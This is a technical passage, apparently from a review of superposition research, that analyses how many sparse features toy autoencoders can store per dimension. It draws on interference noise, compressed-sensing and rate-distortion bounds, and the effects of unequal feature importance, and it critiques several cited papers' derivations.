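Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, take the C = 1 formula as the actual capacity of a layer. They assume that a network with d dimensions stores the d/(p ln(1/p)) most important features and loses the others completely, and derive from this the lowest loss the network can reach. To test this, they trained toy autoencoders with 10, 20 or 40 features, between 1 and 10 dimensions, and p between 0.01 and 0.2, using 20 random seeds per setting. Their features differ in importance, unlike those in the uniform experiment, but their prediction uses the formula's count directly.

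The predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, while a formula with one feature per dimension had no predictive value. The C = 1 formula thus orders the networks well, but its absolute predictions are poor, with an average error of 93.9 percent of the measured loss. Sarkar and Deka explain that the formula systematically overestimates the loss. The abstract gives a median prediction accuracy above 93 percent, which doesn't fit this average error.

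The theorem presents its predicted loss as a minimum, so if trained networks get below it, some of the theorem's assumptions are wrong. One is that a dropped feature adds its full mean square to the loss, p/3 for the toy data. The bias lets the network output the feature's average, which lowers this contribution to p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.2 this is a reduction of 15 percent, too little to account for an error of 94 percent. Networks may also store more features than the formula allows, or store some partially. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

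The test is least informative about rare features, for the same reason as the uniform experiment. At p = 0.01 the formula allows 21.7 features per dimension, so two dimensions should hold all 40 features without loss. Among these settings, it predicts a loss only for 40 features in one dimension. The formula also can't give the capacity when p is high. Sarkar and Deka say it gives one feature per dimension when all features are always active, but ln(1/p) is then zero and the formula diverges.

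### Replications and the limits of the design

Several researchers wrote their own code to repeat the experiments in an early draft of Elhage and colleagues' paper, and their comments appear alongside the original. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the curve of dimensions per feature, including its plateaus. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality, and Spencer Becker-Kahn found consistent patterns in very small networks. The comments contain no numerical comparison, but together they make it unlikely that the plateaus and fractions come from an error in the original code.

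*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives numbers from a small replication with a single random seed. Measured by 1/D_i, its networks had 3.2 to 4.1 features per dimension with 5 dimensions and 2.2 to 2.5 with 20. In both cases the D_i added up to about d while the networks represented more than d features, as expected from the argument about leverage scores. The rule that doubling the dimensions doubles the features requires far more features than dimensions. With a fixed set of features, widening the layer lowers the highest possible number of features per dimension, so the lower number in the wider layer does not contradict the rule.

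The number of competing features affects the shapes they form as well as how many are stored. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, found in a follow-up that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions, especially when features are very rare. Longer training also seemed to help. The follow-up was brief, but it suggests that some of the scatter between the clean fractions comes from networks that had too few features or had not finished training.

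Even long training doesn't guarantee the best arrangement of features. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, the training method that adjusts weights step by step, has trouble moving between geometries and often ends in a suboptimal solution. For networks with two hidden dimensions, they had to train each one several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. McGrath's exact calculation for two features in one dimension shows how this can happen. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and training can reach the better one from a much smaller region of starting weights. A trained network may therefore store more or fewer features than the optimal network would.

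The plateaus may also depend on details of the toy network. Sachan found that the diagrams showing when features share dimensions look quite different with other activation functions. The argument that at most two features per dimension can avoid positive interference relies on the ReLU removing all negative interference without adding to the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, a related toy model with a quadratic activation tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small separate shapes. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the geometry is at least partly specific to their model.

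## Calculations with tolerated error: how the accepted interference sets the count

A recovery theorem fixes the permitted error in advance, but training on average loss sets no such limit, so whether a feature counts as stored depends on how much error we tolerate. At p = 0.05, the ReLU decoder recovers an antipodal pair of on/off features with an R² of 0.947. The packing degree of Shi and colleagues requires a stored feature to have an R² of at least 1 − ε. By that standard, the pair counts as two features per dimension at ε = 0.1 and as none at ε = 0.01.

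A better decoder wouldn't help at the stricter tolerance. When the hidden number is 0, the best guess for each feature is the chance that both are active, about 0.3 percent. Using that guess raises R² only from 0.9474 to 0.9475.

In the pentagon, rare inputs also cause much of the error. At p = 0.05, about 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one and 2.3 percent have two or more. These 2.3 percent cause about two thirds of the total error when the vector length and bias are the ones that work best for very rare features. The decoder leaves about 11 percent of the variance unexplained, so the pentagon counts as storing 2.5 features per dimension at a tolerance of 0.15 and none at 0.05.

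### The ReLU and the bias as a noise filter

With dozens of features active at once, we can't examine every combination separately. It is easier to treat interference as noise. If a is the squared length of a feature's direction and the bias is −aτ, the output for the feature is

ReLU(a(x + ν − τ)),

where ν is the interference divided by a. The network returns exactly zero for an inactive feature as long as ν is below the threshold τ.

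Active features pay for this filter. Features weaker than τ mostly disappear, and stronger ones lose τ. If every feature is either 0 or 1, a larger a undoes the loss completely, because all active features shrink by the same amount. It only partly helps if the strengths vary, because it enlarges strong features too much and can't bring back weak ones. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without interference, the best value is a = (2 + τ)/(2(1 − τ)). The share of the feature's mean square that remains lost is

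(3τ² + τ³)/4.

At τ = 0.25, a is 1.5 and the loss is about 5 percent.

### A rough count for random directions

We can use this to estimate how many features fit in a layer when their directions are random. The calculation below is rough and is not a published theorem.

1. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. The mean square of a toy feature is p/3, so the interference from all m features has a variance of about σ² = pm/(3d).
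2. If the interference is normally distributed, it exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/p)) with a probability below p. A threshold there makes false readings rarer than active features. At p = 0.01, this threshold is 3.03σ, and an inactive feature exceeds it on about one input in 830.
3. Setting this threshold equal to τ gives m/d = 3τ²/(2p ln(1/p)).

This is the compressed-sensing form 1/(C p ln(1/p)) with C = 2/(3τ²), so the constant depends on the accepted threshold. At p = 0.01, storing 2 features per dimension requires a threshold of about 0.25. Storing all 400 features in the 30 dimensions used by Elhage and colleagues, or 13.3 per dimension, requires a threshold of 0.64 and loses about 37 percent of each feature's mean square. Setting C = 1 gives 21.7 features per dimension, which requires a threshold of 0.82 and loses 64 percent.

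The same approach explains much of the gap between average and per-input guarantees. For 100,000 features with 50 active and a tolerance of 1/2, Vompa's condition requires about 6,700 dimensions, while the estimate with τ = 1/2 gives about 1,010. A factor of 3 arises because Vompa allows all active features to be at full strength. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the logarithm, which is ln(2m/δ) = 16.8 in Vompa's condition and ln(1/p) = 7.6 in the estimate. Vompa's logarithm is larger because its condition requires all 100,000 readings to be right at once.

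Guo and colleagues derive the threshold by minimising the loss. Their threshold also approaches σ√(2 ln(1/p)) as features become very rare, but slowly. For p = 0.01, their equation gives about 2.2σ instead of 3.0σ. A feature then exceeds the threshold while inactive on about 1.5 percent of inputs, more often than it is active, but usually by a small margin that adds little to the squared error. At this lower threshold, a given τ allows about twice as many features as in the estimate.

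### The loss of large trained networks

Trained directions are not random, so the estimate needs a test. Exact solutions of the toy autoencoder are rare. Tom McGrath's solution covers only two features in one dimension, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* analyzes only inputs with a single active feature and does not solve for the best weights and biases.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, avoided this problem for large networks with equally important and equally frequent features. Their autoencoder has separate encoder and decoder matrices, whose product M has one row and one column for each feature. In a trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of M were all about 1.29 and the biases about −0.18, both varying by about 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero.

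These patterns become more uniform as the number of features grows. With 8,192 features, every output received nearly the same amount of interference. Cowsik and colleagues also tested whether a few large overlaps dominate a row of M. They found that this becomes less true as networks grow, so the interference approaches a normal distribution. The loss then depends on only three numbers: the diagonal value a, the bias, and the standard deviation σ of the interference. With u for a random strength between 0 and 1, the loss per feature is

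L = (1 − p)·E[ReLU(a(ν − τ))²] + p·E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν − τ)))²].

The first term is the error from false readings of inactive features, and the second is the error in the values of active ones. Training can choose a and τ freely, but it can't make σ arbitrarily small. M has rank at most d, so the argument that bounds the average overlap for one-matrix decoders also applies here and gives

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(m/d − 1).

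For many features per dimension, this is close to the variance for random directions. Directions reach the bound when they spread evenly over all dimensions, forming a tight frame. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives separate evidence that training gets close to this. It observes that toy models use nearly all their dimensions and proves that, when they do, the features form tight frames within separate subspaces.

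#### Weights built by hand

If the loss depends only on these three numbers, weights built without training should perform as well as trained ones. Cowsik and colleagues tested this with a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. They kept d of its m rows and used each column, divided by √d, as the direction of one feature, which gives the lowest possible σ. They then chose a and the bias numerically. The resulting M looks like a patterned carpet, which gives the paper its title. The loss closely matched that of the trained networks across a range of compression ratios.

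The printed formula for the construction doesn't give a Hadamard matrix, because it combines the binary digits of the row and column numbers by exclusive or, which makes all rows equal up to sign. Replacing exclusive or with bitwise AND gives the intended matrix.

The construction relies on a large layer. With four features in two dimensions, one choice of rows gives two antipodal pairs of directions, ±(1, 1)/√2 and ±(1, −1)/√2. Another choice gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 twice each, so two features share every direction and no decoder can separate them. Both arrangements have the same diagonal and the same σ, but only the first is useful.

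Antipodal pairs also show that the match between trained and hand-built weights doesn't prove that either is optimal. A large layer of antipodal pairs has the lowest possible σ for two features per dimension, but its interference is far from normally distributed. Each feature's interference comes from a single partner and is negative when that partner is active and zero otherwise. At p = 0.01, pairs lose 0.5 percent of each feature's variance, whereas evenly spread directions with normal interference lose about 3 percent. If the interference in large trained networks becomes normal even at two features per dimension, as the measurements suggest, then training misses a better arrangement at that ratio.

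### The count with the lowest average loss

The loss formula of Cowsik and colleagues also shows how much accuracy is lost with each additional feature. The table uses p = 0.01, the lowest possible σ, and numerically optimized values of a and τ. The last column multiplies the number of features per dimension by the share of variance the decoder recovers.

| Features stored per dimension | Best threshold τ | Variance lost per stored feature | Features' worth of variance kept per dimension |
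|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 3% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 13% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 13.3 | 0.46 | 41% | 7.8 |
| 17 | 0.52 | 52% | 8.1 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 70% | 7.5 |

The count ranges from 2 to 25 at the same activation probability, depending on the error accepted. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the first row counts as storage, and the pairs in the previous section do better. A network that minimises the total loss would store about 17 features per dimension and recover only about half of each feature's variance. The variance kept changes by only about 4 percent between 13 and 20 features per dimension, so networks with nearly the same loss can have quite different counts.

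As features become extremely rare, the best threshold approaches 0.72 and the best count approaches 0.77/(p ln(1/p)), which is the compressed-sensing form with C = 1.3. This constant happens to fall within the range of effective constants for ℓ1 minimisation, 1.1 to 1.5, at the activation probabilities considered earlier. But ℓ1 minimisation recovers every value exactly, while the network loses 48 percent of the variance.

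#### Dropping features to reduce interference

Guo and colleagues use a similar approach and let the network drop some features. Each stored feature adds interference to all the others. In their approximation for small interference, the loss of a stored feature is 2s²p²(r/d) ln(1/p), where r is the number of stored features and s² is the variance of the strength of an active feature. The loss of a dropped feature is p times the mean square strength. If strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum, the mean square is 4s², so the loss of a stored feature is ½(r/d)p ln(1/p) times that of a dropped one.

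Storing and dropping a feature cost the same when this share reaches 1. The network should stop adding features at half that number, because each new feature also increases the errors of those already stored. The best count is therefore

r/d = 1/(p ln(1/p)).

This is the C = 1 value, reached when every stored feature loses half of its mean square. The constant depends on the distribution of the strengths, and in general C = 4s²/(v² + s²), where v is the average strength of an active feature. For on/off features, s is 0 and the formula implies that a layer can hold any number of features, which is clearly wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't capture how the measured transition changes with s. They also note that it predicts a constant number of features per dimension below the transition, which would require features far rarer than they can simulate.

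A numerical version of the calculation, which averages over the number of active features, does better. When Guo and colleagues compared it with their trained networks of different widths, it correctly predicted both the number of stored features and the loss, although the predicted loss was slightly too high once the network stored all features. One reason is that a normal distribution overestimates how much interference gets past the threshold. They also show that the loss increases when the number of active features varies more, so the network needs more dimensions before it can store all features.

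Cowsik and colleagues assume that very compressed networks treat all features alike, based on what they saw in trained networks. Guo and colleagues find instead that below a certain width, networks split identical features into a stored group and a dropped group. Judging by the table, the difference in loss can be small. With 25 features per dimension at p = 0.01, storing all of them keeps 7.5 features' worth of variance per dimension, and storing only 17 keeps 8.1.

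#### Pairs or evenly spread directions

By the same calculation, a network should store features in antipodal pairs above roughly p = 0.1 and more densely below it. At p = 0.1, pairs and the best arrangement with normally distributed interference both keep about 1.9 features' worth of variance per dimension. At p = 0.05, pairs still keep 1.9, but the other arrangement, which stores five or six features per dimension, keeps 2.7.

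This calculation applies to layers large enough for the interference to be roughly normal. In a layer with 30 dimensions and 400 features, the interference on a given input comes from only four active features on average at p = 0.01. Small shapes such as pentagons and square antiprisms benefit from the exact pattern of overlaps between features, which the normal approximation ignores.

### Whether another decoder could do better

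Cowsik and colleagues also ask how much replacing the ReLU with another function could reduce the loss. Even a decoder that knows which features are active must estimate each active feature's value u from u + ν, and for small σ its mean squared error is at least a constant times σ². The loss per feature is therefore at least of order pσ², or p²m/d. For the ReLU, they prove an upper bound of order p²(m/d) ln(1/p).

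From this they conclude in the abstract that any other function applied to each output separately, or any rule for choosing which outputs to keep, can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. The proofs don't quite show this, because the two bounds differ by a factor of ln(1/p). The main text therefore adds the qualifier "up to logarithmic factors".

The formula of Guo and colleagues implies that, for evenly spread strengths, the ReLU's loss approaches ½ ln(1/p) times pσ² when features are very rare and the number of features per dimension is fixed. A hard threshold, which returns its input unchanged above τ and zero below it, doesn't shrink strong features. It loses only features weaker than τ, which contribute a fraction τ³ of the mean square. In the same limit, τ³ becomes negligible compared with σ², so the hard threshold's loss approaches pσ². The ratio of the two losses therefore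 approaches ½ ln(1/p), which grows as p falls, from 2.3 at p = 0.01 to 6.9 at p = 10⁻⁶.

At a fixed tolerance, however, the feature counts for the ReLU and the hard threshold differ only by a constant factor. If the decoder may lose 5 percent of each feature's mean square, τ can be 0.25 with the ReLU and 0.37 with the hard threshold. The count is proportional to τ², so the hard threshold allows about 2.2 times as many features. Both counts are a constant divided by p ln(1/p).

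The lower bound also assumes normal interference that is independent of the feature, so it doesn't apply to antipodal pairs. With normal interference at two features per dimension, a decoder that knows the active features has a loss of about p²/3 per feature when p is small, while antipodal pairs have a loss of p²/6 with an ordinary ReLU.

Cowsik and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from estimating the values of the active features, not from identifying which are active. They argue that more accurate decoders therefore need a different architecture, because changing the activation function or keeping only the k largest outputs can't fix the problem. ℓ1 minimisation shows that the information is often still in the hidden vector. Vompa proposes one such architecture, a sparse autoencoder that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the hidden vector and corrects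 its estimates, which removes some of the interference instead of filtering it.

### Fewer bits when some errors are allowed

The information limit also becomes weaker when the decoder may make mistakes. Suppose the features are on/off and the decoder may get a fraction D of the m entries wrong. About 2^(mH(p)) patterns of active features are typical, where H(p) is the entropy per feature in bits. A single answer is acceptable for about 2^(mH(D)) of these patterns, so the decoder needs at least 2^(m(H(p) − H(D))) different answers. The hidden vector must therefore carry

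H(p) − H(D)

bits per feature. This is Shannon's rate-distortion function for on/off features, and it applies to every encoder and decoder. It holds for D up to p. At D = p, the requirement is zero, because a decoder that always reports every feature as inactive already achieves that error.

| Fraction of entries wrong, at p = 0.01 | Bits per feature | Saving | Bits for 400 features | Features per dimension, for each bit a dimension conveys |
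|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | – | 32 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.069 | 14% | 28 | 14 |
| 0.005 | 0.035 | 56% | 14 | 28 |

With 400 features, an error rate of 0.005 means two wrong entries on an input with four active features. Nearly all of the most efficient code's errors are omissions, so it misses about half of the active features at this rate and about 10 percent at D = 0.001. The saving is thus slightly larger than the share of active features missed.

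Tolerating errors in the features' strengths lowers the requirement much less. At p = 0.01, identifying an active feature takes about 8 bits, and giving its strength to within a typical error of 0.1 takes about 1.5 bits. Leaving out the strengths entirely would therefore lower the requirement by only about a sixth.

Compressed sensing has similar results for noisy measurements. In *Shannon-Theoretic Limits on Noisy Compressive Sampling* (2010), Akçakaya and Tarokh show that when k is a fixed fraction of m, a number of measurements proportional to k is necessary and sufficient under several criteria of success. When k grows more slowly than m, the number must grow like k log(m − k). In *The Sampling Rate-Distortion Tradeoff for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (2012), Reeves and Gastpar study a fixed activation probability. When d/m and the signal-to-noise ratio are also fixed,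 no decoder can reduce the fraction of wrongly identified features to zero as m grows. But any small fixed fraction is achievable with enough measurements per feature, and in some cases simple decoders perform close to the best possible.

Avoiding false readings on all m features at once requires a threshold of about σ√(2 ln m), which rises with m. If a small fraction p of false readings is acceptable, a threshold of σ√(2 ln(1/p)) is enough for any m. Requiring every inactive feature to read zero therefore takes twice as many dimensions as accepting p = 0.01 at the same τ when there are 10,000 features, and four times as many when there are 100 million.

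## Unequal importance: why networks drop some features and give others a whole dimension

The k log(m/k) bound counts all m features equally, regardless of their importance. But the toy autoencoder's loss weights each feature's error by its importance, so a network can reach a low loss by storing the important features well and ignoring the rest. A low number of features per dimension may therefore mean that the ignored features weren't worth storing, even though the layer had room for them.

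### Features of falling importance

Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with 20 features, 5 hidden dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, so each feature is 30 percent less important than the one before. The top five features carry about 83 percent of the total importance. They repeated the experiment with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, where the top 20 carry about 88 percent. Even without superposition, either network can remove most of the loss by giving each of its top features its own dimension.

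When all features are always active, the ReLU network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. WᵀW is the identity matrix for the stored features and zero for the dropped ones. The biases are zero for the stored features, and each dropped feature's bias equals that feature's average value.

As features become rarer, the network stores more of them, at first in antipodal pairs. The less important features start sharing dimensions before the most important ones do. When features are very rare, all stored features share dimensions, and the network fits in more of them at the expense of some positive interference. The 80-feature network behaves like a rescaled copy of the small one, which makes sense because it has four times as many dimensions, and multiplying importance by 0.9 four times reduces it by about as much as multiplying it by 0.7 once.

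Training can lead a network to drop a feature, store it in a shared dimension, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. On dense data, the network gave two features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stored all five as a pentagon.

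### Two features competing for one dimension

Many features change at once in these experiments, so Elhage and colleagues also mapped the outcomes for a single "extra" feature. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, fixing one feature's importance at 1 and varying the extra feature's importance r from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the activation probability of both features from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram shows where the network drops the extra feature, stores both features as an antipodal pair, or gives the extra feature the whole dimension.

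They compared this map with the losses of three fixed choices of weights: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The earlier calculation for equally important features extends easily to r below 1. If the network drops either feature, it should drop the extra one, which costs r(p/3 − p²/4), while the antipodal pair costs (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is better when

p < 2r/(1 + 2.5r).

For r = 1, this is the familiar 4/7, or 0.57, and for r = 0.1 it is 0.16. If the extra feature is the more important one, the network should drop the other feature instead, and 1/r replaces r in the formula. Below p = 0.16, sharing is therefore best over the whole range of importances in the diagram. The formula also gives the minimum importance a feature needs to be stored. At p = 0.05 it needs about 2.7 percent of its partner's importance, and at p = 0.01 about 0.5 percent.

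The three losses have different slopes where they cross, so the best weights jump from one solution to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, and the trained networks show similar jumps.

#### A mixture of both features

McGrath's bias-free solution, in his comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, allows weights other than the three candidates. The best weights move smoothly from one solution to another as p changes, which McGrath says explains a blurry region in the diagram near the point where the three outcomes meet. In one regime, the best weights make the network output the average of the two features.

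The mixture has an advantage in this regime because the network has no bias. Without a bias, the network outputs 0 for a dropped feature, which gives a loss of p/3 when r = 1. The mixture's loss is only p/3 − p²/4, because the features are never negative and half of x₁ is a better guess for x₂ than 0. The mixture beats the antipodal pair [1, −1] above p = 4/7, or above about 0.58 if the pair can adjust its length. With a bias, storing one feature and dropping the other also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so the mixture only ties when the features are equally important and is worse when they aren't.

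#### Three features in two dimensions

With three features and two dimensions, the network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of them, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Suppose the other two have importance 1. If the extra feature is less important, it should be in the pair, and the choice between sharing and dropping is the same as with two features. If it is more important, it should have its own dimension, however rare the features are. The other two then share a dimension when p < 4/7, and the network drops one of them when p > 4/7.

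Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which the three features form a triangle. With equal importance, unit lengths and no bias, the triangle has a loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8. Pairing two features and giving the third its own dimension has a loss of only p²/3, so leaving out the triangle doesn't change which arrangement is best in this case.

### From one pair to a whole layer

The two-feature formula also predicts which features in the 20-feature network should share a dimension. If a layer stores features only in dedicated dimensions or antipodal pairs, each paired feature adds I_i p²/6 to the loss, whichever feature it is paired with. A dropped feature adds I_i(p/3 − p²/4), and a dedicated one adds nothing. The best layer therefore dedicates dimensions to the most important features, pairs the next most important and drops the rest.

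To store one more feature, the network must make the least important feature that has its own dimension share it. This is worthwhile when p is below 2r/(1 + 2.5r), where r is the importance of the new feature relative to the one that has to share. With importances of 0.7^i and 5 dimensions, the fifth and sixth features form the first pair at p = 0.51. The next pairs form at 0.37, 0.24 and 0.14, and the most important feature has to share only below 0.07. Elhage and colleagues observed features pairing in this order.

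The table shows the best layer for several values of p. The last two columns give the loss as a percentage of the loss of a network that stores nothing and always outputs the averages.

| Activation probability p | Dedicated | In pairs | Dropped | Features stored per dimension | Loss from dropped features | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 1.0 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 1.2 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
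| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 1.8 | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In every row except the last, the network drops most features, but the dropped features account for a small part of the total importance. The calculation excludes pentagons and other dense shapes, so it underestimates the count for rare features.

### Sharing out dimensions by marginal loss

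*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice between dropping a feature, having it share dimensions and giving it a whole dimension as a problem of dividing d dimensions among the features. Each feature i receives a share C_i between 0 and 1, which is its feature dimensionality D_i. Training should distribute the shares to minimize the loss.

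If a little extra dimension would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, the network should move some dimension from the second to the first. At the optimum, extra dimension therefore reduces the loss at the same rate for every feature whose share C_i is between 0 and 1. A feature gets a whole dimension if its rate is still above this common rate at C_i = 1, and nothing if its rate is below it even at C_i = 0.

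The rule requires that extra dimension never increases the loss and that each allocation within the budget is achievable with some weight matrix. It doesn't guarantee that any feature gets a fraction of a dimension. Sharing dimensions reduces the loss if each additional fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the one before. If each helps more, the best allocation gives whole dimensions to some features and nothing to the others.

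#### The fourth-moment condition

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues analyse a model that computes a single number instead of reproducing its input. The target is Σ v_i x_i², where v_i measures the importance of feature i. The network approximates it by squaring each entry of Wx, adding up the squares and adding a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment κ, which is the average of x_i⁴. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

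L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)².

The first term penalises storing features at the wrong strength, and the second penalises interference. Rare features have a high fourth moment, because a feature that is usually zero must take large values to have variance 1. The first term then outweighs the second, so tolerating interference becomes worthwhile.

If each direction has the best length for its share, extra dimension for feature i reduces the loss at the rate

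2[(κ − 1)v_i / ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)]².

When κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, this rate falls as C_i grows, so giving a feature a fraction of a dimension can be worthwhile. When κ is below 3, the rate rises as C_i grows, and the d features with the highest v_i get one dimension each. When κ = 3, the rate doesn't depend on C_i, so if all features are equally important, every allocation that uses all d dimensions is equally good.

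Suppose four features with importances v of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02 compete for two dimensions, and κ is 36. The best shares are 1, 0.74, 0.26 and 0, so the first feature gets a whole dimension, the second and third share the other, and the network drops the fourth. The two features that share a dimension both reduce the loss at a rate of 0.88. The first feature has a rate of 2.0 with a full dimension, while the fourth starts at 0.25. With κ at 3 or below, the second feature would get the whole second dimension and the network would drop the third.

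In general, features share dimensions when their importance v_i lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where the budget determines λ. The upper end of this range is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower end, or 17.5 times for κ = 36. Dropping a feature here increases the loss by (κ − 1)v_i², so the autoencoder's importance I_i corresponds to v_i², not v_i. A factor of 17.5 in v_i is therefore a factor of about 306 in the loss weight I_i.

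For features that are active with probability p and then spread evenly over positive and negative values, Scherlis and colleagues calculate κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If active features all have the same size and a random sign, κ is 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. In the toy autoencoder, equally important features should start to share dimensions at nearly the same values of p, 4/7 for evenly spread strengths and 1/3 for on/off features. The agreement is only suggestive because the two models have different tasks, and toy features are never negative, so their mean isn't 0.

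#### What carries over to the autoencoder

Scherlis and colleagues compared their model with the autoencoder by training both with six features, one of which had a different importance from the rest. They used quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU). In their model, that feature jumped between no dimension and a full one when features were common, and passed gradually through fractions of a dimension when features were rare. In the autoencoder, its share stayed near 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair, over a large region.

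Their analysis of the geometry suggests why. When the shares add up to d, the features fall into blocks that don't interfere with one another, and within a block a feature's squared length is proportional to its share. The quadratic model has one large block, so shares can vary freely. The autoencoder has to return each feature at the right strength, so every stored feature needs a squared length near 1, and features in the same block get nearly equal shares. A split of 0.74 and 0.26 would make the weaker feature's output much too small.

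With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The quadratic model didn't, and neither did the autoencoder with five dimensions. In three dimensions, the six features fit as three antipodal pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for the other five, so the network must drop a feature. This is worthwhile only if the dedicated feature is more than 2/p − 2.5 times as important as the others, which is about 38 times at p = 0.05 and about 198 times at p = 0.01. With five dimensions, the other five features fit into the remaining four as one pair and three dedicated features. The network drops nothing, so any advantage in importance is enough to justify giving the feature its own dimension.

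In their survey, Shi and colleagues restrict the allocation result to independent features and quadratic loss. They caution that in other models, sparsity alone doesn't determine whether sharing dimensions is beneficial, which also depends on which moment of the features matters, whether the features have mean 0, and what the network is trained to do.

### Importance can set the count

Unequal importance can push the number of stored features below the bound, and the marginal rule can be used to roughly estimate how far. Under this rule, the network stops adding features once a new one reduces the weighted loss by no more than it adds to the loss on the others. The loss can be calculated with the approximation by Guo and colleagues, in which each stored feature loses a share ½(N/d)p ln(1/p) of its mean square when the layer stores N features. The estimate is rough because that approximation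 assumes equal importance.

With equal importance, the best count was 21.7 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. With importances of 0.9^i and 20 dimensions, it is about 2.1 and 3.0. The saving from each new feature is 10 percent smaller than the last, so making features ten times rarer adds fewer than 20 features to the best total. Under such a steep schedule, the count reflects the importances more than the capacity of the layer.

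A small experiment gives a rough check on the estimate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy autoencoder with 32 features, 8 dimensions, importances of 0.9^i and p = 0.05. The network dropped the 10 least important features and stored 22, or 2.75 per dimension. The estimated loss is lowest at 22 features too, but the exact match is partly luck, because storing 21 or 23 would change the estimate by less than 0.3 percent and because the formula assumes that many features interfere at once, while on average only 1.6 of the 32 were active. The formula also overstates the loss in such a small layer, since eight antipodal pairs storing only 16 features would have a lower loss than the formula gives for 22.

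### Making the comparison fair

The dropped features have zero directions, so we have to leave them out before applying the bound. On average, 1.1 of Bal's 22 stored features are active, so the C = 1 formula, pN ln(1/p), gives 3.3 dimensions. The network uses 8. If we included the dropped features, the formula would give 4.8 dimensions for 32 features, and it would look as if the network had failed to store features it had room for, when storing them was optional.

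Two networks could have the same feature count even if one drops half of the total importance and the other drops 3 percent. The count should therefore come with the weighted loss from the dropped features, as a share of the loss of a network that stores nothing. If all features have the same variance, this is the dropped features' share of the total importance. It is 6.6 percent for Bal's network. In the 20-feature experiment with dense data, it is 17 percent at one feature per dimension.

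The number of stored features does not show how accurately the network recovers them. *The Signs Were Always There* reports both a count and an accuracy for its replication, but its accuracy figures cover only the represented features. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the network represents 41 features and recovers 97.5 percent of their importance-weighted variance, which excludes the 59 features it dropped. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, it represents 16 and recovers 86 percent. Because the average gives more weight to important features, some of the 16 could be much less accurate than 86 percent suggests. A recovery theorem requires the same accuracy for all of them, so the individual R² values are the better test.

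To decide which features the network dropped, Bal recommends checking the squared length of each direction as well as its feature dimensionality, and treats a feature as dropped when its squared length is below 0.1. The advice is sound, but Bal's formula for feature dimensionality, unlike the one Elhage and colleagues use, doesn't scale the feature's own direction to length 1 before computing the overlaps. As a result, a direction about a millionth as long as the others can score 1, as if it had its own dimension. With Elhage and colleagues' formula, the same direction scores nearly 0.

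The mistake appears to affect Bal's results for equally important features. When all features are always active, the table lists all 160 as having a dedicated dimension, though the layer has only 20. The count of 22 stored features doesn't depend on this formula, because the directions of the other 10 had shrunk to nearly zero.

Training time also affects how many features appear to share dimensions. Bal's control case has 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, so each feature can have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps at p = 0.01, about 82 percent of the features still appeared to share dimensions. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to settle. A short direction in a briefly trained network may therefore belong to a feature that the network would store with more training.

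## Unequal activation frequency: what replaces a single k when features differ in rarity

Features can also differ in how often they are active. Dropping a rarely active feature adds little to the average loss, as with an unimportant feature, but a rarely active feature also seldom interferes with the others. Replacing k by pm in the formula k log(m/k) assumes that every feature has the same activation probability p. If feature i has probability p_i, the average number of active features is k = Σ p_i, but this number no longer determines how many dimensions a layer needs.

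### Adding up the entropies

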